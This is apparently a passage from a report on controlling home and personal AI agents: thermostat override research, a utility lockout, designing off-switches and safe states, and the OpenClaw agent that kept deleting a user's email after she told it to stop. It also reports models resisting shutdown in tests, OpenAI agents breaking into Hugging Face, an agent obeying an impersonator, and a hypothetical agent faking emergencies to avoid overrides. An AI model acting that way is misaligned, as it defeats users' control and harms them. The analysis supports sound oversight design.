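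Frequent new commands cause a similar problem even when no program is checking for differences. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues (*Beyond Automation*, 2026) tested price-responsive control on 75 thermostats in 63 California homes between February 2023 and July 2025. In one two-week trial in May 2025, their software sent a command at the start of each hour to make the setpoint follow the electricity price. Participants received up to seven notices per control period. No thermostat completed all its commands on any test day, and the team left the trial out of its energy estimates.

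Bourg and colleagues attribute the failure to notification fatigue and general dissatisfaction. The weather may also have contributed, because that brand of thermostat rejected commands only when it wasn't in cooling mode, and many households may not have needed cooling in May. Still, hourly commands are a poor design for residents who object, because they may have to override the 16:00 command and then another at 17:00.

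In the same project, people who opted out tended to set the thermostat about 1 °F (0.6 °C) past their earlier setting. One possible reason is that some people treat a thermostat like a valve, mistakenly believing that a bigger turn cools the room faster, as about a third did in research Sharma cites. A resident who turns the dial to 23 °C and leaves an indefinite hold in place will use more electricity than if the agent had never acted.

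### How often people override

*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) covers the events most like the energy agent's afternoon. On average, they began at around 15:00 and lasted three hours. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) reports a much higher figure for events in which a utility adjusted the setpoints of Ecobee users who had agreed to share their data. Sharma also gives figures from an earlier pilot, Smart Energy Solutions.

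| Source | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarran and colleagues | 6,389 thermostats in North America, summer 2019 | Overrides during events that targeted air conditioners | 12.9% |
| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | Ecobee users who share their data | Setpoint adjustments that interrupted the utility's control | 35% |
| Pilot described by Sharma | Smart Energy Solutions participants | Overrides and opt-outs | 10% in a 3-hour event, up to 30% in an 8-hour event |

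The length of the event explains much of the spread in override rates within the pilot. If 10% of participants override in three hours, and the hourly chance of overriding is constant, then 1 − 0.9^(8/3), or about 25%, will override in eight hours. Sarran and colleagues also found that the length of an event affected the override rate.

Opt-out counts also depend on how an opt-out is defined. Bourg and colleagues recorded one whenever anything, including another smart home system, changed the setpoint or the mode before the event ended. A schedule conflict between two automations would therefore be counted in the same way as an override by a dissatisfied customer. Thermostats that rejected the command at the outset and those that never received it were counted separately. One of the two thermostat brands in the study had a permanent hold that blocks automatic adjustments. A resident who uses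 it refuses every event in advance but is not counted as an opt-out.

Override rates also depend on whether a study counts events or households. If every household had the same 12.9% chance of overriding each event, three quarters of them would override at least once in ten events. The real share is probably lower, because the same people tend to override repeatedly. According to Sarran and colleagues, the main predictor of overrides was how often occupants normally changed their thermostat. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), based on about 5,000 Ecobee households, found that past overrides predicted later ones and that semi-detached houses generally had the highest override rates of any housing type.

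Because of this concentration, utilities can lower the override rate by removing the people who override, without making anybody more comfortable. Bourg and colleagues report that utility programmes routinely do this. Xcel Energy, a utility serving Colorado, Minnesota and other states, reviews customers' opt-out rates every year and reserves the right to remove frequent objectors or change their terms. A programme that has removed such customers for several years will report fewer overrides than a new one, even if the events are identical.

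Together these differences could account for the gap between 13% and 35%, but it isn't clear how much each contributes. Heat doesn't have a consistent effect. Sarran and colleagues found that outdoor temperature affected overrides, while in the much smaller California project the opt-out rate stayed steady as temperatures rose.

None of these figures measures how many people objected. To override a change, someone has to be at home or have the app, notice the change, mind it and know how to override it. Many people are out at 15:00. Researchers from the University of California, Davis interviewed nine participants in the California project, and none of those with the first brand of thermostat remembered seeing a notice in the app or on the device. So a 12.9% override rate is better read as a minimum level of objection than as 87% approval.

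### How quickly people override

Sharma measured how long people take to respond, using data from about 1,400 single-occupant homes whose owners had shared their Ecobee records up to September 2018. Response time ran from any change to the setpoint until the occupant next changed it by hand. To exclude people who were out, Sharma counted a case only if motion sensors indicated that someone had been at home throughout and the response came within two hours.

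Half of the people who changed the setpoint by 2 °F (1.1 °C) had done so within about 30 minutes. For a change of 8 °F (4.4 °C), the median was about 15 minutes. Adding homes with several occupants, for a total of about 27,000, barely changed either figure. The energy agent's change of 3 °C falls between the two, which suggests a median of roughly 20 minutes, or 16:20.

The 2 °F and 8 °F figures are the sizes of the person's correction, not of the automatic change. Sharma takes the size of the correction as a measure of how far the earlier setting was from comfortable. The medians exclude everyone who put up with the change or took more than two hours to correct it, so they don't mean that half of all residents will have acted by 16:20. More than half of the corrections reversed a setting that the occupant had chosen earlier, and demand response events were too rare in the data to analyse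 separately, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to an uncomfortable setting than of how they respond to a utility.

People correct small unwelcome changes later than large ones, so a system can keep a slightly unpleasant setting for longer. If it raised the temperature by half a degree every half hour, residents might not object until the house was close to 27 °C.

The relationship isn't proportional, though. If people acted once a fixed amount of discomfort had built up, measured in degrees multiplied by minutes, they would respond to an error four times as large in a quarter of the time, about 7 minutes. The observed median is twice that. One likely reason is that a room takes time to follow its thermostat, so for the first few minutes a large change feels much like a small one.

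In the single-occupant homes, about a quarter of the corrections came within ten minutes, before the occupants could have felt the temperature change. Sharma suggests that they had seen or heard the thermostat change, or knew its schedule. If so, people correct visible changes faster, which is a reason to show "27 °C until 19:00" on the wall even after the veto window has closed.

Sharma proposes using these response times to return the setpoint to the occupant's preference at about the time an override becomes likely. This would sacrifice little of the reduction in load, which is greatest in the first 20 to 30 minutes. But a designer could also use the response times to choose changes small enough that most people leave them alone for half an hour. A system that adjusts its steps only to minimise overrides could arrive at either approach, and its override rate would look equally good.

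An override after 20 minutes is useful in a house because the rooms warm slowly. If they gain 1.5 °C an hour once the cooling cuts out, they are only half a degree warmer at 16:20. No human override could have saved PocketOS's database in time. Overrides suit actions whose effects build up gradually, while actions with sudden effects need a veto beforehand or a way to restore what they changed.

### What an override costs, and who pays

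Utilities have reason to want fewer overrides. Sarran and colleagues found that the share of the expected power reduction lost to overrides was of the same order as the override rate. Programmes that deliver less than promised can also face penalties. Sharma reports that these came to $3.7 million in 2017.

One response is to charge for the override. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a programme in Sacramento with more than 30,000 participants, who can always change their thermostats back. A few hundred of them are also on a special tariff that adds $0.50 per kilowatt-hour during events and takes off $0.02 in off-peak and mid-peak hours throughout the summer. An air conditioner that draws 3 kW and runs half the time uses 4.5 kWh in three hours, so a customer who stays cool through an event pays up to $2.25 more.

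Charging a price leaves the dial working and lets people decide whether using it is worth the money, though richer households can more easily afford to. In Sacramento, customers on the special tariff reduced their electricity use by more, but Liddell and colleagues can't tell whether the price caused this, because until 2026 the utility recruited only people whose past use suggested they would save money on the tariff without changing anything.

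The Sacramento utility has also tried shortening events for customers who tend to drop out. For one event in 2025, it put customers who had saved energy only in the first two hours of earlier events into a two-hour group. This accommodates a customer's likely objection instead of penalising it, but the utility has to learn from past behaviour, which raises other problems.

### The phone alert in California

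A message can reduce overrides too. During a heatwave in 2022, California's grid operator issued a "Flex Alert" every day from 31 August to 9 September, asking people to use less electricity, mostly between 16:00 and 21:00. It published the alerts on social media and websites, and sent them directly only to people who had signed up. On 6 September, with the grid close to its limit, the state's emergency office sent an alert to 27 million mobile phones.

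*Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies* (Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani, 2025) used Ecobee data to compare what happened before and after that message. The sample had 3,274 California households enrolled in automatic demand response, 5,180 that were not, and a control group of 3,706 unenrolled households in four nearby states. The enrolled households received the same appeals as everyone else, but on some days their thermostats also changed automatically.

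Before the phone alert, a demand response event raised the average cooling setpoint of enrolled households by 0.36 °F (0.2 °C). After the alert, the effect was 1.07 °F (0.6 °C), about three times as large. Households that weren't enrolled barely responded to the ordinary alerts, and that response faded after the second day. After the phone alert, they raised their setpoints by an average of 0.3 °F.

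Anderson and colleagues conclude that the alert made people less likely to override the automatic change. They measure overriding by whether a thermostat was on hold. About a quarter of all thermostats were on hold during peak hours before the heatwave. Events after the phone alert reduced that share by 5.1 percentage points among enrolled households, while the 1.5-point reduction from events before the alert was not statistically significant.

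This evidence is weaker than the evidence on setpoints. The two estimates differ by 3.6 points, and their standard errors are 1.7 and 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the difference is about 1.7 times its standard error. A hold is also an imperfect sign of an override, since a resident can use one to save more energy by keeping the house warmer.

The days before and after the alert differed in other ways. One of the earlier events fell on Labor Day, when more people were probably at home to notice a warm room. More than 70,000 customers lost power on 5 and 6 September, so by the later events many Californians had another reason to take the risk of blackouts seriously. The study provides good evidence that something about the emergency made people keep the automatic setting, but it is less clear how much of that was due to the message.

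#### Information or pressure

The alert explained that extreme heat was straining the grid, gave the time when the request would end, and warned, "Power interruptions may occur unless you take action". After reading that, someone who had thought of the event as a minor money-saving scheme could reasonably decide to put up with a warm evening. Because the ordinary alerts had reached relatively few people directly, many may have first learned of the problem from this one.

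But it was also an instruction from the government, sent through a channel reserved for emergencies. In the economic model that Anderson and colleagues use, such an appeal adds a moral cost to cooling, which "acts effectively as a tax on consumption". In this model, some people kept the higher setting because they would have felt bad about lowering it, even though they would have been more comfortable. Anderson and colleagues estimate this loss to households at $3.5 million over the ten days, compared with a benefit of $67.5 million from avoiding blackouts.

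In households outside the demand response programme, cooling setpoints stayed about 0.4 °F higher for almost two weeks after the emergency ended, which suggests that not everyone was still choosing the setting deliberately. Anderson and colleagues think people probably just left the thermostat where it was.

The data can't separate the effect of information from the effect of pressure. A test could send some households the facts as an ordinary notification and others the same facts as an emergency alert. If both groups overrode equally often, the facts would explain the effect. A good test would also record who still overrode. The California message asked people to cut back "if health allows", so it should have reduced overrides made for mild discomfort but not those made by people at medical risk, and a thermostat log can't show whether it did.

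On balance, the alert seems a fair way to influence whether people override. Its warning was true, it gave people a reason they could judge for themselves, and their thermostats still worked. The same technique would be more worrying if an energy agent wrote its own notices. If its developers scored it on how few people override it, describing every afternoon of expensive electricity as an emergency would improve its score, at least until residents stopped believing the notices. Doing so would breach Soares and colleagues' condition against manipulation, if that condition protects residents as well as programmers.

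Anderson and colleagues also cite field experiments by Brandon and others (2022), in which people often overrode the energy-saving settings on smart thermostats and so eliminated the potential savings. This is the usual argument for discouraging overrides, though a setting that many people reject may also be a bad one.

### The day the dial stopped working

A utility can also disable the override. One of the two brands that Bourg and colleagues tested lets the company running an event block manual changes. The researchers didn't use this feature, but Xcel did something similar in Colorado in August 2022.

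On a Tuesday that month, with temperatures above 90 °F (32 °C), Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada. The thermostat displayed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). He told Denver7 that he had always been able to override such messages before (*Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*). Xcel confirmed that it had locked about 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours. Some people reported on social media that their homes had reached 88 °F (31 °C).

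The affected customers had all joined AC Rewards, a programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. It had run for six years without locking customers' thermostats. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that 22,190 of Xcel's 1.5 million Colorado customers were enrolled.

#### The utility's argument

Xcel said hot weather and heavy air conditioning use had coincided with an unexpected outage at a Pueblo power plant. Emmett Romine, a company vice president, told Denver7 that customers had chosen to join and agreed to give up some control in exchange for the payments. He acknowledged that the event was briefly uncomfortable but said it helped everybody.

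There is a serious argument for limiting overrides. A blackout affects people who never joined the programme and can kill those who depend on electricity for their health. An override by one participant shifts a little of that risk onto everybody else. The grid operator also needs to know in advance how much load it can shed, which is hard if customers can withdraw their reductions on the hottest afternoon. When South Dakota's regulator asked what would happen if all customers opted out at once, Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) answered that the company could call mandatory events if the regional grid operator required them.

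The Colorado lock may have added only a few megawatts of savings. Bourg and colleagues give an average reduction of 0.54 kW per participant across several evaluations of California programmes, after allowing for those who override. At that rate, 22,190 participants would save about 12 MW in an ordinary event. Blocking overrides would add nearly 2 MW if 13% of participants normally overrode, and about 6 MW if 35% did. These figures are rough, since Colorado homes and an emergency afternoon may not resemble the California average. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the Flex Alerts, which left every thermostat working, reduced California's peak demand by 800 to 1,300 MW. The case for the lock therefore depends more on the certainty of the reduction than on the extra power, unless the grid is so close to failure that a few megawatts matter.

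#### What customers had agreed to

Talarico complained that he hadn't known Xcel could lock the thermostat. He also didn't think the situation was an emergency, a word he associated with danger to life. He said it didn't "sit right" with him to lose control of the thermostat in his own house, however rarely it happened.

Xcel did disclose on its website that customers could opt out of events except in rare system emergencies, according to 9NEWS. The terms it filed for Minnesota customers in 2019 distinguish "voluntary events", which customers can leave at any time, from "mandatory events", which they can't. Xcel may call a mandatory event only after a Level 2 alert under national reliability rules, which means that the system can no longer meet customers' expected demand. Xcel promises to notify customers by email.

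One strength of these terms is that they suspend the override only under a narrow condition, which Xcel can't declare just because power has become expensive. A household could sensibly accept such a rule in advance, much as people accept that a lift won't take calls during a fire.

Their weakness is that a customer may read them once, when signing up for $100, and then not encounter the rule for six years. The dial works in every event in between, so the customer learns to expect that it always will. An email is also a poor way to tell someone standing at a thermostat what is happening, and it doesn't reach a guest. The Minnesota terms require customers to make reasonable attempts to restrict other people's access to the thermostat, which also limits who can override an ordinary event.

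The Minnesota terms also set no maximum indoor temperature and make no exception for illness. A house with a setpoint of 79 °F could still reach 88 °F, perhaps because its air conditioner couldn't keep up. The terms also allow Xcel to switch the compressor off and on in 15-minute periods, regardless of the setpoint. So limiting how far a utility may move the setpoint doesn't limit how hot the room gets. A safer lock would release at a stated room temperature and let a resident end it immediately by declaring a medical need. Some people would abuse that option, but Xcel already tracks opt-outs, and Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) explains that the company can change the terms for customers who abuse opt-outs.

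In August 2025, high temperatures and a power plant outage again led Xcel to issue an emergency alert, according to the Colorado General Assembly. An undated enrolment page for AC Rewards, which covers Colorado, says that customers "stay in complete control" and can "opt out of any event, any time". The page doesn't mention mandatory events, so if Xcel can still call them, a customer who relied on it would be as surprised as Talarico was.

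## Switching a system off

If the energy agent resets the thermostat to 27 °C every time a resident turns it down, the resident will eventually want to switch the agent off. But an ambient system usually has parts in several places, and stopping one can leave the others running.

### Where a stop can act

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt an AI agent: the model, the interfaces through which the agent reaches other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Halting the agent at any one of these places does not stop everything. The table below gives a similar list for the home energy agent, assuming it runs on a computer outside the house.

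| Where the stop acts | What a person does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Device power | Switches off the air conditioner at the fuse box | The agent keeps sending commands, and the air conditioner may follow the latest one when power returns |
| Local controller | Blocks outside commands at the thermostat | The agent keeps planning, and may reach the air conditioner through another app |
| Cloud service | Unlinks the thermostat from its online account | The thermostat keeps its last setting, and the resident's own app stops working too |
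| Agent runtime | Ends the program | The setpoint stays at 27 °C, and something may restart the program |
| Credentials | Revokes the agent's access to the thermostat | The program keeps trying, and its access to other accounts still works |
| Scheduled tasks | Deletes the 16:00 job | A change already under way continues, and the next price forecast may create a new job |
| Copies and sub-agents | Ends each one | Any that the person doesn't know about keep running |

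It is usually best to switch a system off through its runtime or its credentials. As Perez points out, a model only produces requests. It can output a request for 27 °C, but the runtime stores the password and sends the command. Because the runtime is conventional software, a person can end it or revoke the password whatever the model produces. Stopping only the model is less reliable, since the runtime may still carry out requests it has already received.

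The order of the steps also matters. Ending the program at 16:40 cancels the 19:00 return to 24 °C, unless the agent has already stored it on the thermostat. Turning the dial first doesn't help if the agent's next check changes it back. The safest sequence is to revoke the agent's access, set the dial to 24 °C and then end the program. The resident should also check that the program stays off, because background programs often run under a supervisor, a small program that restarts them after a crash and may handle a manual stop the same way.

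Sub-agents, the helpers that the main agent starts, may need a separate stop command. *Slash commands*, a reference page for agent software, lists one command for stopping and another for aborting one or all of the sub-agents in a session. Someone who knows only the first command could stop the main agent and assume that the work has ended.

Finding every copy of an agent can be harder still. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test, and 700 of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The service an agent acts on can therefore also stop it, even when nobody there knows who runs the agent. A home thermostat can do the same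 by refusing outside commands.

The further from the house a stop is made, the more people it affects. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. If the energy agent's model provider had to withdraw its model to stop one household's agent, every other household using that model would lose its agent too.

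### Emergency stops on machines

Factories have dealt with some of these problems for decades. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, one person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, and the stop must override all the machine's other functions. The usual device is a red button on a yellow background. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, so somebody has to start it again deliberately.

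Software off-switches often take more than one action to use, or let the system restart without anyone deciding that it should. The control may be three menus deep, behind a login, and an agent may start again when the computer reboots or the next price forecast arrives.

A separate standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories. The right-hand column applies them to an agent that manages email.

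| Category | What the machine does | What an email agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | End at once, even in the middle of a command |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Finish or cancel the current command, save a record, then end |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop with the power still on | Pause and wait for instructions |

ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and neither is always better. Perez gives the example of Washington's escalators, which normally stop with a "glide stop" that slows the steps to a standstill within 60 inches (1.5 m). An emergency stop is immediate and can injure riders.

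Category 0 suits an agent that is deleting email, because a half-finished deletion is better than a complete one. An agent moving records between two databases could leave some of them in neither, so it should have a few seconds to finish or cancel the current transfer, after which the program ends whether or not it has finished. The "pause" button in many agent products resembles category 2. Pausing leaves the program running with all its credentials, so it works only if the program is working properly.

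### Why a heating system needs a safe state

Cutting the power is a poor way to stop some machines. In a chemical plant, the running process may keep heat and pressure under control, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. Plants also commonly have valves that move to a safe position when they lose power or a signal. Engineers decide in advance what condition a stopped plant should be in, and design it to reach that condition if the power fails.

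A house in winter has no such arrangement if somebody stops the energy agent by switching off the heating at the fuse box. A simple cooling model shows how long the occupants have. If the house starts at 20 °C, the outdoor temperature is −10 °C and the house's time constant is τ hours, the indoor temperature after t hours is

T(t) = −10 + 30 × e^(−t/τ)

A well-insulated house has a longer time constant. The rooms fall to 5 °C after about 28 hours if τ is 40 hours, and after about 14 hours if τ is 20. Pipes in outside walls or the attic will reach freezing before the rooms do. Switching the heating off for an hour is harmless, but doing so before a weekend away could burst a pipe. Many boilers start automatically when the temperature nears freezing, but that protection also needs electricity.

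A better safe state would be for the thermostat to return to its own schedule, ignore outside commands until a resident reconnects the agent, and keep the house between, say, 16 and 26 °C. The thermostat has to store these instructions itself, because the agent can't send them once it is switched off. The upper limit matters in a heatwave, when switching off the cooling could endanger an elderly resident. The EU AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state but, as Perez notes, doesn't define "safe state".

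Connected devices can also lose their controls by accident. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon's AWS cut many products off from the servers they depended on. Some internet-connected beds made by Eight Sleep were stuck in a raised position or too warm. The beds had power and their motors and heaters were intact, but the app had stopped working and owners had no local way to send a new command. Eight Sleep later added control over Bluetooth, which works without the internet.

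Another remedy is to make each command expire. Perez describes proposals for AI processors that stop working unless somebody periodically renews their authorisation. A thermostat could similarly hold a setting of 27 °C for only 30 minutes at a time. If the agent renews the setting at 16:40 and a resident then ends the program, the thermostat returns to 24 °C by 17:10. If the connection failed, the household would lose some of its savings, but the loss would be small. Expiry is safe only if the setting that follows is safe, so an expired heating command should return the boiler to its ordinary schedule rather than turn it off.

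### Four messages to OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can act without a prompt, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said her copy had started deleting her email and continued despite her attempts to stop it.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. She had asked OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Yue said her instruction to wait disappeared in the process.

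The agent then began clearing out the inbox. One of its commands, labelled a "nuclear option" in a comment, was to move everything from before 15 February to the trash except emails on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally, in capitals, to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, and she ran to the Mac mini to stop it there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-written incident summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

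The evidence comes almost entirely from Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer (2026) suggests the episode may not have been genuine, mainly because she never sent "stop" on its own. Someone had replied to her that this would have ended the run, and that she could repeat the word if several tasks were waiting. But a person watching her email disappear could easily write a longer sentence, and Yue, who called the episode a "rookie mistake", had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed her.

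OpenClaw's *Chat commands and stopping* now lists twenty English phrases that abort a run when a user sends one as a separate message. They include "do not do that", "stop don't do anything" and "stop openclaw", the words of Yue's last three messages. The match suggests the developers added them because of her case, although the documentation doesn't give a date for the additions.

The longer list makes a stop more likely to work, but people still have to use one of the listed phrases. Neither "Stop, that's my work inbox" nor "please stop deleting things" is on the list. The software may treat such messages as ordinary input, and the sender can't tell in advance whether it will.

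### Why a typed stop can fail

An agent can keep working for some time after a person types a message telling it to stop. OpenClaw's documentation on message handling describes one setting that holds a new message until the agent finishes its current batch of commands, and two others that hold it until the whole run ends. Only the "interrupt" setting ends the run at once. This documentation may not describe the version that Yue used.

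How long a message waits depends on what the agent is doing. Yue also saw the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old" in the commands. If a single command contains the whole loop, a message that waits for that command to finish will arrive when there is nothing left to delete.

Replit's *Message Queue* describes a similar arrangement in a coding agent. A message typed during a task waits until the current turn ends, unless the user moves it forward. A separate Stop control interrupts the work. Replit processes waiting messages automatically only while someone has the project editor open. If a user typed "don't change the database" and closed the laptop, the agent might still not have received the message the next day.

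Compaction can also remove an earlier instruction to stop doing something, just as it removed Yue's request to wait. OpenClaw's *Queue steering* says that the agent can't take in a new message during a compaction the user has started by hand, so the message has to wait until the run ends.

A model may keep working even after a stop instruction reaches it in time, because the instruction is only one of the things it takes into account. It may apply "stop" only to the current email and move on to the next, or give more weight to the original task. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests. Firmer wording doesn't remove this problem, because the model still has to interpret the instruction and act on it.

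A model can also fail in the opposite way, by obeying too readily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Any shutdown method that relies on the model complying with a request has this weakness, no matter who is authorized to use it.

### Controls on a separate path

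An out-of-band control reaches the system by a different path from its ordinary instructions. Yue had one at her Mac mini, where she could end the program from the keyboard without the model reading anything. From her phone she could use only the chat, which also carried the agent's ordinary instructions.

Controls differ in how much of the ordinary path they bypass. The table compares four controls for the energy agent, again assuming that the agent runs on a computer outside the house.

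| Control | Works if the model ignores it | Works if the runtime is faulty | Works if the internet is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typed request to the model | No | No | No |
| A stop phrase that the runtime recognises | Yes | No | No |
| Revoking the agent's access in the thermostat account | Yes | Yes | No |
| A switch on the thermostat that blocks outside commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A resident away from home can't use the switch on the wall, so the agent also needs a way to be switched off remotely. Having both is better than having two buttons in the same app, which would both fail if the phone lost its connection.

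Sending a stop command by a separate path doesn't guarantee that the action will stop. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, part of the documentation for software that controls small laboratory motors, explains that the stop command skips the queue because an ordinary request would arrive too late. But it can't interrupt a movement to a set position once the motor has begun. An agent's stop command can fail in the same way if it prevents the next command but leaves the current one running. Developers need to test the stop command during the longest and most damaging action the agent can take.

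The agent must also be unable to change the control. If the energy agent can operate a resident's phone, an off-switch in an app on that phone isn't independent, because the agent could turn itself back on. The same applies to an agent with administrator rights on its own computer. Perez describes a 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in which malware targeted the safety controllers, which were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. Investigators discovered the malware only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. The controllers were separate from the plant's other equipment, but the attackers could still reprogram them.

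Users should also confirm that the agent has stopped without relying on its own messages. Krebs on Security quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester who had found hundreds of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. He warned that an intruder could filter the messages a user sees and alter the agent's replies. A reply of "I have stopped" would then not be evidence that it had. The resident should check the thermostat, and the owner of an email account should check whether messages are still disappearing.

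People also need ways to limit an agent without shutting it down. If they can only leave it running or shut it down, they may hesitate until the harm is serious. Besides shutting down the energy agent, a household could limit it to one change an hour, pause it until tomorrow or remove its access to the bedroom. These controls should also sit outside the model, so that they don't fail in the same way as a typed request.

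### Which products document a stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found that 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented way to stop them, although they can work autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

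Three of the four products without a documented stop can run as ambient systems. The Index reports that agents built with IBM watsonx and n8n can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and that HubSpot's agents can run on automatic triggers. These agents may start when nobody is watching, so their users need a way to stop them more than people typing into a chat window do.

The survey relied on public documents and demonstrations and didn't test any controls. A product may have a stop button that its documentation doesn't mention, or a documented button that doesn't work. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. *Further Details*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, dates the survey to 31 December 2025, so some of these products may have changed since.

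After giving a task to the browser agents Browser Use or Perplexity's Comet, users couldn't easily step in until the agent had finished. This is a weakness because these agents can buy things and submit forms, and a harmful step may take only a second.

### Switches that nobody presses, and switches that people press by mistake

A stop button works only if somebody uses it. Perez recounts an accident at a Boston-area station in February 2026, when an escalator caught a man's clothing and tightened his shirt around his throat. People walked past him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button nearby. An employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

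The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, as may news coverage of the death. Washington's transit authority had once chosen not to advertise its buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs after one of its escalators strangled a rider.

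People are less likely to switch off an ambient system, because they may not know it is there. A label on a thermostat, for example, could say that an agent controls it and that holding the button for three seconds will stop the agent.

Sometimes the person who wants to switch a system off can't reach the switch. In November 2017, neighbours in Pinneberg, near Hamburg, called the police about loud music in the middle of the night. The officers found nobody at home, entered the flat and unplugged an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the Alexa voice assistant. Unplugging it needed no account and worked at once, but the plug was behind a locked door, and the owner didn't know that the speaker was playing.

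A switch can also be too easy to use. Nest made a smoke alarm called Protect that people could silence by waving a hand. In April 2014 the company stopped selling it because laboratory tests had shown that someone might trigger the gesture by accident. In a real fire, a person waving smoke away or hurrying past could have delayed the alarm. Nest disabled the gesture over the internet in alarms that were online, but owners of the others had to act themselves.

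How easy a system should be to switch off depends on whether stopping it by accident would do more harm than failing to stop it when needed. If a child stops the energy agent by accident, the household loses one afternoon's savings, so the button can be large and need no password. Silencing a smoke alarm by accident could kill someone, so silencing it should take a deliberate action, and the alarm should sound again after a few minutes if the smoke is still there.

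### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez provides the only large count of stops in real incidents. He used the AI Incident Database, which Wang and colleagues also searched, and which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He developed his categories on 80 of these, fixed them, and then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400. He settled disagreements by written rules. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

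| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by the developer or another private organisation | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical cutoff | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of the incidents. In the rest, an organisation usually decided to stop it. Built-in cutoffs, the closest thing to an off-switch, account for only 32 of the 241 stops.

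The 80% isn't a failure rate for off-switches, because Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. Withdrawing a system afterwards didn't qualify. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping centre and then resumed its patrol. The centre took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop. The database also tends to miss incidents that someone stopped before they caused harm. Most of its entries involve misinformation, deepfakes and biased decisions, rather than systems like a thermostat or an email agent.

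The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents (Cohen's kappa 0.46) and on whether a stop would have been feasible in about 60% (kappa 0.32). Kappa can look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still poor. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which both models agreed and changed his coding in five, so agreement between the models doesn't guarantee the right answer.

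#### Missing stops and unused ones

Perez judged that 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop could have had one. In most of those, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use or require them. That result depends partly on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar material as a legal problem.

The pattern was reversed among agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, as the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Perez calls this breakdown exploratory because he hadn't registered it as a hypothesis in advance. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots, only six software agents, and one another type of system. The missing technology was sometimes something other than a button. The security robot, for example, couldn't detect the child in time.

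Perez's figures also imply that unused stops were more common than missing ones among agentic systems. Of the 120 agentic incidents in the database, 38 (32%) ended in a stop. A stop was possible but absent in 35 of the other 82, so one must have been available but unused in the remaining 47. The exact split is doubtful because "absent" and "unused" are among the hardest categories to tell apart in his scheme. But if it is roughly right, installing more off-switches would address fewer than half of the incidents that did not end in a stop. In the others, somebody needed to notice the harm sooner, know that the switch existed or be willing to use it.

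## Undoing what has been done

If a resident switches off the energy agent at 17:00, the house is still warm, because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Repair requires information that the software saved before it acted, and few agent designs provide for that. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory of past work, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offer any way to roll back.

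### Three ways to undo an action

The simplest way to undo an action is to restore a snapshot. Software saves a copy of the current state before the action and restores it if somebody objects. For a thermostat, the snapshot would contain the setpoint, the mode, the schedule and any hold. Nobody has to work out what the action changed, as long as the snapshot covers all of it. But restoring it also erases every later change, including the ones people wanted.

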